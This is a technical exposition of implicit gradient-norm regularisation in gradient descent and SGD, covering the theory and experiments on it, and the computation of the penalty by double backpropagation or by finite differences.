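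Over a whole run, the modified loss approximates gradient descent well but not exactly. From Barrett and Dherin's starting point (2.8, 3.5), with x = 1, y = 0.6 and their moderate learning rate of 0.025, gradient descent reaches a minimum with sharpness 4.18. Gradient flow ends at 4.57 on the original loss and at 4.29 on the modified loss. The penalty therefore accounts for about 70% of the shift, and higher-order terms account for the rest. These terms matter here because η times the sharpness is 0.73 at the start.

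### Minibatches in shuffled order

Smith and colleagues extended the analysis to SGD as practitioners usually run it, with each example visited once per epoch. The training set splits into m = N/B minibatches. Let gₖ and Hₖ be the gradient and Hessian of minibatch k at the parameters θ where the epoch starts. By the time SGD reaches minibatch j, the earlier steps have moved the parameters by about −η times the sum of the earlier gradients, which changes the gradient of minibatch j by −ηHⱼ times that sum. At the end of the epoch the parameters are

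θ − η Σₖ gₖ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ + O(m³η³).

The first sum is m∇L whatever the order of the minibatches, so there is no noise at first order in η after a complete epoch. Minibatch order affects only the double sum, where k runs over the minibatches that came before j.

Smith and colleagues average this double sum over all possible orders. Every order has a reverse, in which each minibatch that came before another comes after it. The average is therefore half the sum over all pairs of different minibatches:

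½ Σⱼ≠ₖ Hⱼgₖ = ½ [m²H∇L − Σₖ Hₖgₖ].

Gradient flow on L for a time mη produces the term (m²η²/2)H∇L, which accounts for the first part. What remains is −(η²/2) Σₖ Hₖgₖ, or −(η²/4) times the gradient of Σₖ‖∇Lₖ‖². A flow lasting mη yields this remainder if the loss contains an extra term of (η/4m) Σₖ‖∇Lₖ‖². The modified loss for SGD is then

L + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖².

This is the minibatch version of the penalty, again with μ = η/4.

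The two losses used earlier, ℓ₁ = (3/2)(θ + 1/3)² and ℓ₂ = ½(θ − 1)², illustrate the averaging over minibatch orders. Their average has its minimum at θ = 0, so full-batch gradient descent started there stays there. With η = 0.1 and one example per minibatch, an epoch of SGD from the same point ends at 0.01 if ℓ₁ comes first and at −0.03 if ℓ₂ does, which average to −0.01. The modified loss has a slope of η/2 = 0.05 at 0, so to leading order its gradient flow also moves θ by −0.01 over the epoch's duration of 0.2.

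This result depends on the shuffling. If SGD draws each minibatch independently, it may pick the same example twice. The four possible two-step sequences then end at −0.17, 0.01, −0.03 and 0.19, which average to exactly 0. Beneventano (2023), in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, notes that SGD with independent draws has the same average path as full-batch gradient descent. Visiting each minibatch once rules out the pairs in which a minibatch follows itself, and the penalty represents the missing terms, Σₖ Hₖgₖ. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) similarly treats independent draws as penalising gradient variance, but the calculation does not support this for the average path.

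### The variance term and the linear scaling rule

The composition of the minibatches also changes from one shuffle to the next. Averaging over random divisions of the data, with Γ again the variance of the per-example gradients, splits the penalty in two:

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4B) · [(N − B)/(N − 1)] · Γ.

Full-batch gradient descent also has the ‖∇L‖² term. The variance term arises only with minibatches, and its coefficient is close to η/(4B) when the dataset is large. This term can make SGD drift away from a minimum of L where the model does not interpolate the training data.

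With small minibatches the variance term usually dominates, and then η and B matter only through their ratio. This yields the linear scaling rule, which practitioners already used, of doubling the learning rate when doubling the batch size. Suppose ‖∇L‖² = 1 and Γ = 1,000 in a very large dataset. With B = 10 and η = 0.01 the penalty is 0.2525, and with B = 20 and η = 0.02 it is 0.255. Scaling to B = 1,000 and η = 1 gives 0.5, because the full-batch term, which grows with η regardless of B, is then as large as the variance term.

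Smith and colleagues tested the rule on a small wide residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs at constant learning rates. Networks trained with different batch sizes reached similar test accuracy at equal η/B, as long as the batches were not too large. The researchers expected the rule to fail for very large batches but lacked the computing power to test that.

### What the SGD result covers

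The derivation describes the mean over runs that use the same minibatches in different orders, and a single run can differ noticeably from that mean. In the two-example case, the mean shift is −0.01, but the individual runs lie 0.02 on either side of it. Both the shift and the spread are of order η², whereas drawing minibatches independently produces a spread of order η. Smith and colleagues also describe removing the spread at this order by running one epoch and then running the next through the same minibatches in reverse.

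Rosca and Deisenroth derive a modified loss for a few consecutive steps of SGD, using the actual minibatches in the order they were sampled. It contains a full-batch gradient penalty and a term that rewards alignment between each minibatch's gradient and the gradients of earlier minibatches, evaluated at the starting point of the sequence. This loss describes an individual run, but it has to be rebuilt for every new starting point.

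A more serious restriction is that mη has to be small, since the neglected terms are of order m³η³. Smith and colleagues call this "an extreme approximation". In their main experiment the best learning rate was 2⁻⁶ with minibatches of 32. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so m is about 1,560 and mη about 24. The neglected terms would then be small only in directions where the curvature is well below 0.04. In the typical training set-ups that Beneventano lists for MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, mη ranges from below 1 to several hundred. Most of these set-ups use momentum, which makes the effective value about ten times larger.

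Beneventano drops the assumption that mη times the curvature is small. In flat directions he recovers the variance penalty of Smith and colleagues, but in directions of high positive curvature the extra effect of shuffling mostly fades and SGD behaves, on average, like full-batch gradient descent. The formula is therefore more reliable for movement along a valley of good solutions than across it. He still assumes that mη‖∇L‖ is small, which is most plausible late in training.

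*Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies both modified losses to networks that operate on graphs, where examples are linked to one another. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) cites many similar results, including some for momentum and Adam.

### Measurements on MNIST

Barrett and Dherin looked for the effect in networks that classify MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained fully connected networks with 50 to 1,600 units per layer at learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5, and kept only those that fitted the training data perfectly. Networks trained at larger learning rates had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. When they added random noise to the parameters, the slope of these networks' loss also stayed gentler, and the networks lost less accuracy.

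Such comparisons depend on when the networks are measured. The gradient shrinks as any network converges, and a larger learning rate converges in fewer steps, so a small gradient after a fixed number of steps may only mean that training has progressed further. Fixing the number of steps times η instead gives every network the same duration of gradient flow, but networks with large learning rates have then seen far less data. Barrett and Dherin therefore measured each network at its best test accuracy. This removes the most obvious effect of learning speed, and it is also when a practitioner would want to stop training.

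Comparing networks at their peak test accuracy does not equalise their training loss. Near a good fit, the squared gradient norm falls roughly in proportion to the loss, so a network that peaks at a lower training loss will have a smaller gradient even without a penalty. The ratio ‖∇L‖²/L is a better measure, and Barrett and Dherin report that it was also smaller at larger learning rates, both after a fixed number of steps and after a fixed duration. But near a good fit this ratio measures curvature, and the stability limit of 2/η pushes curvature down as the learning rate η rises, whether or not the penalty has any effect. In minibatch training, a larger η also amplifies the noise. Full-batch runs at a width of 400 showed the same pattern, so minibatch noise is unlikely to explain all of it, but these runs cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the stability limit.

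Choosing the moment by test accuracy has a further cost, since the same test images then select the networks and grade them.

The comparison across widths is even weaker evidence. Barrett and Dherin define the penalty as the average squared derivative, ‖∇L‖²/P for a network with P parameters, and its strength as ηP/4. Their product is (η/4)‖∇L‖² for any P, so the theory does not give larger networks a larger coefficient. But plotting the penalty against its strength creates a downward trend, because P divides one and multiplies the other. The widest networks have about 230 times as many parameters as the narrowest, so at the same learning rate and gradient norm they would appear to have 230 times the regularisation strength and a penalty 230 times smaller. Because the definitions alone can produce this trend, only comparisons at a fixed width test the prediction.

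Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, repeated the experiment using a separate validation set to choose when to measure, and found the same overall pattern. To measure the coefficient directly, they took five full-batch steps from each selected network and compared each step with an accurate numerical solution of gradient flow over the same time. They computed this solution with a fourth-order solver, because smaller Euler steps would have introduced a smaller version of the error they wanted to measure. They then estimated the coefficient by fitting the discrepancy to a multiple of H∇L, and report that this recovers the predicted η/4. They used smooth activation functions so that the second derivatives exist, whereas Barrett and Dherin's networks used ReLU units, whose gradients jump.

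Rudoler and colleagues present this as a calibration of their estimator, "not as an independent proof" that the penalty explains test accuracy. The formula follows from a Taylor expansion, so it has to hold for small enough steps. The measurement also shows that the leading term describes single steps of trained networks at practical learning rates. It does not show how much the accumulated effect changes the solution that training finds.

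### Repeated steps on the same minibatch

An older explanation for the benefits of large learning rates and small batches is that noise leads training towards solutions that generalise. It treats the minibatch gradient as the full gradient plus random noise, and SGD as an approximation to a stochastic differential equation, meaning a gradient flow with continuous random noise. The strength of this noise depends on η and B only through the ratio T = η/B, called the temperature. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) derives the linear scaling rule from this account. Doubling both η and B leaves the temperature unchanged, so it should give the same distribution of parameters after the same number of epochs. The scaling rule therefore does not help us decide between the two explanations.

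Smith and colleagues devised n-step SGD, which takes n gradient steps of size α on the same minibatch before moving on to the next. These steps move the parameters about as far as one step of size nα, so to first order n-step SGD is equivalent to ordinary SGD with learning rate nα and temperature nα/B, where B is the batch size. If temperature determines test accuracy, the two methods should perform alike when nα is the same.

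Backward error analysis gives a different prediction. Splitting a step into n smaller ones brings the path on each minibatch closer to gradient flow, which reduces the discretisation error but leaves the noise from the choice of minibatch as it was. The modified loss becomes

L + (α/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖²,

so the penalty depends on the small step α. At a fixed nα, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with minibatches of 32, and tuned the learning rate for each n. The best test accuracy was 93.5% for n = 1 and 88.8% for n = 16, although the 16-step version made 16 times as many updates. Larger n still did worse when the number of updates was equal, and when they also tuned the number of epochs. They attribute the drop to networks with larger n becoming unstable at smaller α, which capped the implicit penalty.

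This counts against temperature as a sufficient explanation, because repeating steps preserves the first-order noise but still lowers accuracy by nearly five points. But the comparison may not have been at equal temperature, because instability at n = 16 may have set in early enough to put the best value of nα out of reach.

In their second experiment, they trained a wide fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with minibatches of 16. Test accuracy was nearly the same for different n at equal α, even though the temperatures differed by the factor n. The best accuracy also hardly changed with n. The temperature account predicts instead that the accuracy curves for different n should line up when plotted against nα.

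Both experiments support an effect of finite step size, but they do not show that the gradient-norm penalty causes it. Anything else that depends on the size of the individual step would fit as well, including the stability limit, which lies near 2/α for steps of size α. The experiments also do not rule out a role for noise in general. *Global Convergence of SGD On Two Layer Neural Nets* (2022) cites 2021 experiments in which a stochastic differential equation did track SGD on real networks. *On the different regimes of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) divides the combinations of η and B into regions and finds that temperature governs training in one of them, at small batch sizes, while other regions are dominated by a large first step or behave like full-batch gradient descent.

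### Adding an explicit penalty to the implicit one

Training on an explicitly penalised loss also takes finite steps, so it acquires an implicit penalty of its own. Let P = L + μ‖∇L‖² be the penalised loss. Gradient descent on P follows the flow of P + (η/4)‖∇P‖², and since ∇P = (I + 2μH)∇L, this is

L + μ‖∇L‖² + (η/4)‖(I + 2μH)∇L‖².

In a direction of curvature λ, the squared gradient has a total coefficient of μ + (η/4)(1 + 2μλ)². When 2μλ is much smaller than 1, the total is simply

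μ + η/4.

With μ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the simple sum is 0.075. The fuller expression gives 0.080 at a curvature of 1 and 0.15 at a curvature of 10. A curvature of 10 is the stability limit for these values, where the expansion is no longer reliable. The penalties add in the same way for SGD if both use minibatch gradients.

The implicit share of the total penalty varies considerably between experiments. In the main explicit-penalty runs of Smith and colleagues, μ was about 0.0039 and the learning rate was 2⁻⁹, so the implicit penalty added about 0.0005, or 11% of the total. Geiping and colleagues set μ to exactly η/4, so in their full-batch runs the implicit coefficient was as large as the explicit one. Because the implicit penalty contributes η/4, the explicit coefficient should be (η′ − η)/4 to imitate an ordinary run with a larger learning rate η′. In the runs of Smith and colleagues, matching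 η′ = 2⁻⁶ would take μ ≈ 0.0034, one-eighth less than η′/4.

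## Computing the penalty by double backpropagation or finite differences

Each step of descent on the penalised loss needs the penalty's gradient, 2H∇L. The update uses the Hessian H only through the product H∇L, a vector with one entry per parameter. For a network with 11 million parameters, roughly the size of the image classifier ResNet-18, the full Hessian has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries and would take nearly 500 terabytes to store in single precision. Zhao and colleagues, however, write that optimising the gradient norm directly would involve calculating the full Hessian, and approximate the penalty for that reason.

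The product is a derivative along a single direction. If the parameters move away from θ with velocity v, the gradient changes at the rate

Hv = d/ds ∇L(θ + sv), at s = 0,

and the penalty needs this rate for v = ∇L. One can get it exactly by differentiating the gradient computation, or approximately by subtracting the gradients at two nearby points. The one-parameter loss L = θ⁴/4 at θ = 1 makes a good test case. Its gradient θ³ is 1 and its second derivative 3θ² is 3, so H∇L is exactly 3.

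### Double backpropagation

Backpropagation computes an ordinary gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs a minibatch through the network to get the loss, and the backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back through every layer. The backward pass is itself a sequence of simple operations, so automatic differentiation software can record it as a graph and differentiate it in turn. In pseudocode:

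```
loss  = L(θ; minibatch)
g     = gradient of loss with respect to θ, recording every operation
total = loss + μ * sum(g²)
θ     = θ − η * (gradient of total with respect to θ)
```

In the test case, the second line records g = θ³. The squared norm is then θ⁶, and its derivative 6θ⁵ equals 6 at θ = 1, which is 2H∇L.

PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision examples* (2020) includes working code for a gradient penalty computed by double backpropagation. Setting `create_graph=True` makes PyTorch record the gradient computation. Without it, the gradient g is treated as a constant, so the penalty has no gradient with respect to the parameters θ. The example takes the square root of the summed squares, so it penalises the unsquared norm with a coefficient of 1. Omitting the square root and multiplying by μ gives the squared penalty. This also avoids a failure where the gradient is exactly zero,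 because the square root has an infinite derivative there.

Double backpropagation uses a lot of memory. Ordinary backpropagation stores each layer's activations until the backward pass has used them, and double backpropagation also has to keep the intermediate values of the backward pass. Karakida and colleagues list three sets of values that must stay in memory: each layer's activations, the error signals from the backward pass, and the gradients of the weights.

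Barak Pearlmutter described another exact method in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (1994). It computes the derivative along v of each value in the gradient computation, alongside the value itself. In the test case, θ = 1 changes at rate 1, so θ² changes at rate 2 and the gradient θ³ at rate 3, which is H∇L. The method suits software with forward-mode automatic differentiation, which computes derivatives in the same order as the values. Geiping and colleagues mention that some frameworks lack this mode, so exact products take more computation there.

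### Finite differences

A finite-difference penalty needs only ordinary gradients. With g = ∇L(θ), there are three common estimates of H∇L:

- forward: [∇L(θ + εg) − g]/ε
- backward: [g − ∇L(θ − εg)]/ε
- centred: [∇L(θ + εg) − ∇L(θ − εg)]/(2ε)

The errors of the forward and backward versions shrink in proportion to ε, and that of the centred version in proportion to ε². In the test case, the gradient is 1.1³ = 1.331 at the forward point for ε = 0.1 and 0.9³ = 0.729 at the backward point, which gives the first column below:

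| Estimate of H∇L (exact value 3) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 3.31 | 3.0301 |
| Backward | 2.71 | 2.9701 |
| Centred | 3.01 | 3.0001 |

On a quadratic loss the gradient is linear in θ, so all three are exact for any ε.

The forward version is the usual choice. Karakida and colleagues give it as an algorithm, which in the notation used here (their γ is 2μ) reads:

1. g ← ∇L(θ), on the current minibatch
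2. θ′ ← θ + εg
3. g′ ← ∇L(θ′), on the same minibatch
4. h ← (g′ − g)/ε
5. θ ← θ − η(g + 2μh)

Line 1 is the gradient that ordinary training computes anyway. Line 2 takes a small step uphill, and line 3, the only expensive addition, computes a second gradient there. Line 4 estimates H∇L. Line 5 then updates the original θ, not θ′. With ε = 0.1 and μ = 0.05, the test case gives g = 1, θ′ = 1.1, g′ = 1.331 and h = 3.31. The update direction is 1 + 0.1 × 3.31 = 1.331, compared with 1.3 for the exact penalty. (It equals g′ because 2μ = ε here, which makes the update identical to that of unnormalised SAM.)

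Line 3 must treat θ′ as a fixed point, which is easy to get wrong. If the software instead differentiates L(θ + ε∇L(θ)) with respect to θ, including the ∇L inside the brackets, it has to compute a second derivative after all. The estimate h then approximates 2H∇L, which makes the penalty twice as strong as intended and gives h = 7.3 in the test case. Zhao and colleagues present dropping the inner derivative as a further approximation, but the Taylor expansion behind line 4 doesn't contain that derivative.

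Subtracting εg from θ′ to recover θ leaves small rounding errors in the parameters. Geiping and colleagues instead restore the original values from a copy.

### Operation counts and running times

Karakida and colleagues compare the methods by counting matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work. Take a fully connected network with D layers. Layer l multiplies the previous layer's activations by its weights, Uₗ = WₗAₗ₋₁, and applies an activation function φ to each entry, Aₗ = φ(Uₗ). An ordinary gradient then takes:

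- D multiplications for the forward pass;
- D − 1 for the error signals, Bₗ = φ′(Uₗ) ∘ (Wₗ₊₁ᵀBₗ₊₁), where ∘ multiplies entry by entry;
- D for the weight gradients, Gₗ = BₗAₗ₋₁ᵀ.

The total is 3D − 1. A forward difference computes two such gradients, so it takes 6D − 2.

Double backpropagation differentiates all 3D − 1 multiplications in the original gradient computation. Each has two factors, and the chain rule needs one new multiplication for the derivative with respect to each factor. This gives 6D − 2 new multiplications, or 6D − 4 because the input data needs no derivative in two of them. Adding the original gradient brings the total to 9D − 5. Pearlmutter's method also takes about 9D multiplications if it reuses the values from the first gradient, since the derivative of a product has two terms. A centred difference takes about 9D as well, because it needs one gradient to find the direction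 and one at each of the two displaced points.

| Method | Multiplications | With 10 layers | Measured run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 3D − 1 | 29 | – |
| Forward difference | 6D − 2 | 58 | 3 h 14 min |
| Centred difference | 9D − 3 | 87 | 4 h 27 min |
| Double backpropagation | 9D − 5 | 85 | 8 h 40 min |

Geiping and colleagues timed these methods while training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch steps on eight graphics processors. The centred difference took 1.4 times as long as the forward one, close to the predicted 1.5. Double backpropagation took 2.7 times as long as the forward difference, although it needs no more multiplications than the centred one. The multiplication count therefore leaves out a large part of its running time, some of which is probably spent storing and fetching the extra intermediate values.

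Karakida and colleagues found a similar gap in minibatch training on a single A100 GPU. They timed fully connected networks and ResNets of 18 to 152 layers on CIFAR-10, with batches of 256. The time per epoch grew almost linearly with depth for both the forward difference and double backpropagation, as expected from the count, but the forward difference was more than twice as fast for the ResNets. They caution that running time depends heavily on the hardware and software.

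Smith and colleagues put the overhead of differentiating the penalty at "typically 5-10x", so they used a small network for their experiments. The count implies only a factor of three over ordinary training. But if a forward difference takes twice as long as an ordinary gradient, the run times above imply that double backpropagation takes around four to five and a half times as long as an ordinary gradient, near the lower end of their range.

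Finite differences also save memory. The two gradient computations run one after the other, so the second can reuse the memory that held the first's activations. After the first computation, the program has to keep only g and a copy of the parameters.

Finite differences can save even more for input-gradient penalties. In 2019, Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation impractical for large networks, so they estimated the size of the input gradient from the difference between two values of the loss. Their ImageNet training took only 50% longer than standard training.

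### Choosing ε

Two errors pull ε in opposite directions. The truncation error, which comes from ignoring the curve in the gradient between the two points, grows with ε. The rounding error grows as ε shrinks, because g′ and g become nearly equal and the division by ε magnifies whatever error remains in their difference. The test case shows both if one rounds the gradients to three decimals:

| ε | g′ before rounding | g′ after rounding | Forward estimate |
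|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.331 | 1.331 | 3.31 |
| 0.01 | 1.030301 | 1.030 | 3.00 |
| 0.0002 | 1.000600 | 1.001 | 5.00 |
| 0.0001 | 1.000300 | 1.000 | 0 |

Real computers carry more digits, but the same loss of precision happens at smaller values of ε. Karakida and colleagues tried values from 10⁻⁵ to 1 and observed numerical instability when ε was too small.

A fixed ε also has the disadvantage that the length of the uphill step, ε‖∇L‖, changes during training. With ε = 0.05, the step has length 0.5 where the gradient norm is 10 and 0.0005 where it is 0.01. Geiping and colleagues instead set ε = 0.01/‖∇L‖, a rule they took from work on the automated design of networks, so that the step always has length 0.01. They found similar results with values between 0.001 and 0.05, which apparently replaced the 0.01 in the rule. The rule needs a safeguard against division by zero when the gradient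 vanishes.

Single precision is accurate enough for this step length. On the processors Geiping and colleagues used, repeated computations of the same full-batch gradient differed by a few parts in ten million. Suppose the gradient has length 0.25 and points in a direction of curvature 10. An uphill step of 0.01 then changes the gradient by about 0.1, which is roughly a million times more than the variation between repeated computations. When they repeated their training runs in double precision, the results did not differ significantly.

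These considerations concern only the accuracy of the estimate. Karakida and colleagues got their best test accuracy with a forward difference and an ε of around 0.1, where the truncation error is no longer negligible.

### Mixed precision and compiled code

Many training runs use 16-bit numbers for part of the arithmetic to save time and memory, which is risky for finite differences. An uphill step of length 0.01, spread evenly over 11 million parameters, changes each by about 0.000003. Near 0.05, a plausible size for a weight, neighbouring numbers in the common float16 format are 0.00003 apart. About nine in ten such weights would round to the same number before and after the step, and the rest would change by ten times the intended amount. This can still happen when the weights are stored in single precision, if the software converts them to 16 bits before each multiplication, as automatic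 mixed precision does. The simplest remedy is to compute both gradients in single precision.

Double backpropagation has a different problem with float16. Very small gradients round to zero, so mixed-precision training multiplies the loss by a large scale factor before the backward pass and divides the gradients by it afterwards. A penalty computed from the scaled gradients is too large by the square of the factor, which is about a million for a factor of 1,024. PyTorch divides the gradients by the factor before computing the penalty, adds the penalty to the loss, and scales the total for the second backward pass. Finite differences also need unscaled gradients, because a scaled g in line 2 would make the uphill step 1,024 times too long.

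Double backpropagation can also fail in code compiled with `torch.compile`, which speeds up PyTorch code by translating it in advance, including the backward pass. It works in uncompiled PyTorch, as a user demonstrates in the forum thread *Double backward in torch2.0?*. But a 2025 thread, *Torch.compile emits double backward error even when the corresponding function is disabled*, reproduces an error message about compiled code not supporting it, so it is worth testing the combination on the PyTorch version in use. Finite differences avoid the restriction because they never differentiate a backward pass.

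Compiled code can also produce wrong gradients without any error message, according to PyTorch's *torch.compile has different autograd semantics* (2025, last updated June 2026). By default, the compiler assumes that the backward pass runs under the same mixed-precision setting as the forward pass, but PyTorch recommends running the backward pass outside it. Users who follow this recommendation have to set `backward_pass_autocast` to "off".

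### Minibatches and batch normalisation

Both gradients in a finite difference have to come from the same minibatch. Otherwise the difference between the two minibatches' gradients, divided by ε, dominates the estimate. The two losses used earlier, ℓ₁ = (3/2)(θ + 1/3)² and ℓ₂ = ½(θ − 1)², have gradients 3θ + 1 and θ − 1. At θ = 0 with ε = 0.01, using ℓ₁ for both gradients gives (1.03 − 1)/0.01 = 3, the correct product for ℓ₁. Using ℓ₂ for the second gradient gives (−0.99 − 1)/0.01 = −199. Any other randomness in training must also be the same in both passes, including the random crops of the images and the units disabled by dropout.

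Batch normalisation complicates finite differences. During training, it normalises with the mean and variance of the current minibatch, and it also updates running averages of these statistics for use at test time. The second forward pass would mix statistics from the displaced parameters θ′ into the running averages, so one should freeze the averages during that pass. The layer should still normalise with the minibatch's own statistics, because switching it to test mode would change the loss function between the two gradients.

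Batch normalisation also makes each example's loss depend on the other examples in its minibatch, so the per-example penalty no longer has a clear meaning. Smith and colleagues trained without batch normalisation to stay close to their theory. Geiping and colleagues kept it, but divided the training set into fixed blocks of 128 images and used the same blocks for normalisation and the penalty.

Both algorithms penalise the minibatch gradient when applied to one minibatch at a time. Penalising the full-batch gradient requires accumulating g over the whole training set before taking the uphill step, and then accumulating g′ over the whole set too.

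An option that takes less computation is to calculate the direction g on one minibatch and both gradients in the difference on a second, drawn independently. Each draw then gives the Hessian of the second minibatch times the gradient of the first, and the average over many draws is the full-batch product H∇L. With ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ as the minibatches and θ = 0, the four possible combinations give 3, −3, 1 and −1. These average to the correct value of 0, although a single draw can be far off.

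The size of the penalised group can also change by accident. When a minibatch is too large for one processor, several processors usually take a share each. If each processor takes its own uphill step, the penalty applies to the gradients of the smaller shares. Averaging g across the processors before line 2 restores the penalty on the whole minibatch but requires an extra round of communication.

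## Why the method of computation changes the trained network

On a quadratic loss, double backpropagation and finite differences give the same penalty gradient. On a neural network's loss they don't, and Karakida and colleagues found that the choice affects test accuracy. They also give an exact formula for what a finite difference computes. The change in the gradient along the uphill step is the integral of its rate of change, so

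[∇L(θ + ε∇L) − ∇L]/ε = H̄∇L, where H̄ = (1/ε) ∫₀^ε H(θ + τ∇L) dτ.

H̄ is the average Hessian along the uphill step. Double backpropagation uses the Hessian at θ, and a backward difference uses the average over a downhill step of the same size. In the test case L = θ⁴/4 with ε = 0.1, the curvature is 3 at the starting point θ = 1, 3.63 at the end of the uphill step and 2.43 at the end of the downhill step. The averages over the two steps are 3.31 and 2.71, which are the forward and backward estimates found earlier.

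The Hessian of a linear model with squared error depends only on the data, so the curvature is constant. All the methods then follow the same path to the same solution, so any difference between trained networks must come from nonlinearity. Where the curvature increases uphill, as it does in the test case, the forward version is the strongest of the three.

With a large ε, the finite-difference update is usually not the gradient of any penalised loss. The derivatives of a gradient form a symmetric matrix, but differentiating ∇L(θ + ε∇L) gives a matrix that contains the product of the Hessians at two different points, and such a product is symmetric only in special cases. A finite-difference penalty therefore needs to be studied as a separate update rule.

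### The comparison on CIFAR

Karakida and colleagues trained each network with all three methods over a grid of settings and averaged five runs per setting. For the two smaller networks on CIFAR-10, μ ranged from 0.00005 to 2.5. The best test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network and data | Forward | Backward | Double backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 57.6 |
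| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 59.5 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, augmented | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 71.2 | 70.3 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100, augmented | 81.2 | 80.2 | 80.3 |

The appendix gives the ResNet-34 dataset as CIFAR-10 in one place, but an accuracy near 60% fits CIFAR-100. "Augmented" means that training used randomly cropped and flipped images. The forward difference performed best in every row, and it worked best with a fairly large ε of around 0.1. Standard deviations were between 0.1 and 0.6 points, so some of the gaps are small by comparison, but the forward difference's consistent lead is hard to attribute to chance.

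The comparison is somewhat unfair to double backpropagation, which has no ε to tune. For the wide network, its best result comes from 5 settings, against about 25 for each finite difference. The best of 25 noisy results tends to be higher than the best of 5, and the settings here were also chosen using the test images. But the backward difference had as many settings as the forward difference and still scored 0.2 to 1.3 points lower.

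A second comparison avoids the problem by fixing μ at 0.25 for the fully connected network and 0.025 for ResNet-18. At large ε, the forward difference beat double backpropagation by more than one standard deviation on both networks. A stronger effective penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the grid search tuned μ separately for each method.

### Diagonal linear networks

For one simple family of models, theory predicts the advantage of the forward step. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied diagonal linear networks, which predict

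f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ, with βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

The prediction is linear in the inputs x, but the loss is not quadratic in the trained parameters u and v. Setting a = u + v and b = u − v gives ab = u² − v², so each coordinate is a copy of the earlier model abx.

With more features than training examples, many choices of β fit the data perfectly. The one that training finds depends on the initial scale s, where every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at s. Under gradient flow each product uᵢvᵢ keeps its initial value s², for the same reason that a² − b² never changed in abx. It follows that βᵢ changes at a rate proportional to

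uᵢ² + vᵢ² = √(βᵢ² + 4s⁴).

When s is large, this factor is close to 2s² for every coordinate. All coefficients then have nearly the same effective learning rate, as in ordinary linear regression, and training ends at the perfect fit with the smallest L2 norm, √(Σβᵢ²). When s is small, the factor is close to |βᵢ|, so coefficients that are already large grow fastest. Training then ends near the perfect fit with the smallest L1 norm, Σ|βᵢ|, which is usually sparse, with most coefficients near zero.

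Take one training example with x = (1, 2) and y = 2. The fit with the smallest L2 norm is β = (0.4, 0.8), and the one with the smallest L1 norm is (0, 1). The formula that Woodworth and colleagues derived gives:

| Initial scale s | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

A sparse solution helps when the true relationship depends on only a few features. The number of examples needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas for the smallest-L2 solution it grows in proportion to the number of features.

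The gradient-norm penalty makes the product uᵢvᵢ shrink during training, so the network ends up where plain gradient flow would have taken it from a smaller initial scale. To see this, let the loss be (1/4N) Σⱼ rⱼ², where rⱼ is the residual on example j, and define pᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ rⱼxⱼᵢ. The gradient with respect to uᵢ is pᵢuᵢ, and with respect to vᵢ it is −pᵢvᵢ. Let p′ᵢ be the value of pᵢ at the uphill point. Writing sᵢ² for the product uᵢvᵢ, the flow with a finite-difference penalty obeys

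d(ln sᵢ)/dt = −2μpᵢp′ᵢ.

For the exact penalty, p′ᵢ = pᵢ, so the right-hand side is −2μpᵢ² and the scale shrinks while pᵢ is nonzero. For abx, this is the shrinkage of a² − b² described earlier.

A forward step strengthens the effect because the uphill point is, to first order, the place where gradient flow was a time ε earlier, when the errors were larger. Replacing p′ᵢ(t) by pᵢ(t − ε) and integrating over the whole of training gives

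final sᵢ ≈ s · exp(−2μ[∫₀^∞ pᵢ² dt + (ε/2)pᵢ(0)²]).

This is Karakida and colleagues' theorem without its terms in ε² and μ². For a backward step, ε is negative and the second term weakens the shrinkage. If pᵢ decays exponentially at rate κ, a forward step multiplies the exponent by 1 + κ|ε| and a backward step multiplies it by 1 − κ|ε|. With κ = 2 and |ε| = 0.1, the exponent is 20% larger or smaller than under the exact penalty. For small |ε|, the formula supports only the claim that backward differences have a weaker bias towards sparse solutions than the exact penalty does, whereas Karakida and colleagues describe them as biased away from sparse solutions.

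The theorem holds for squared error, continuous-time training and small μ. It assumes that training reaches a perfect fit, and that the length of the parameter vector and the total loss over training stay below bounds that don't depend on μ or ε. When μ and ε are both small, a companion result guarantees that the final scale with a forward step is at most s · exp(−μεpᵢ(0)²/2) wherever pᵢ(0) is nonzero.

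In the simulations, the network had to recover a sparse target from 50 examples with 100 features, with μ = 0.01. Larger forward steps made the solutions sparser and lowered the effective scale, the test loss and the largest Hessian eigenvalue after training. Beyond some step size the effective scale rose slightly again, and at still larger steps training diverged. Larger backward steps raised the effective scale, as the theory predicts.

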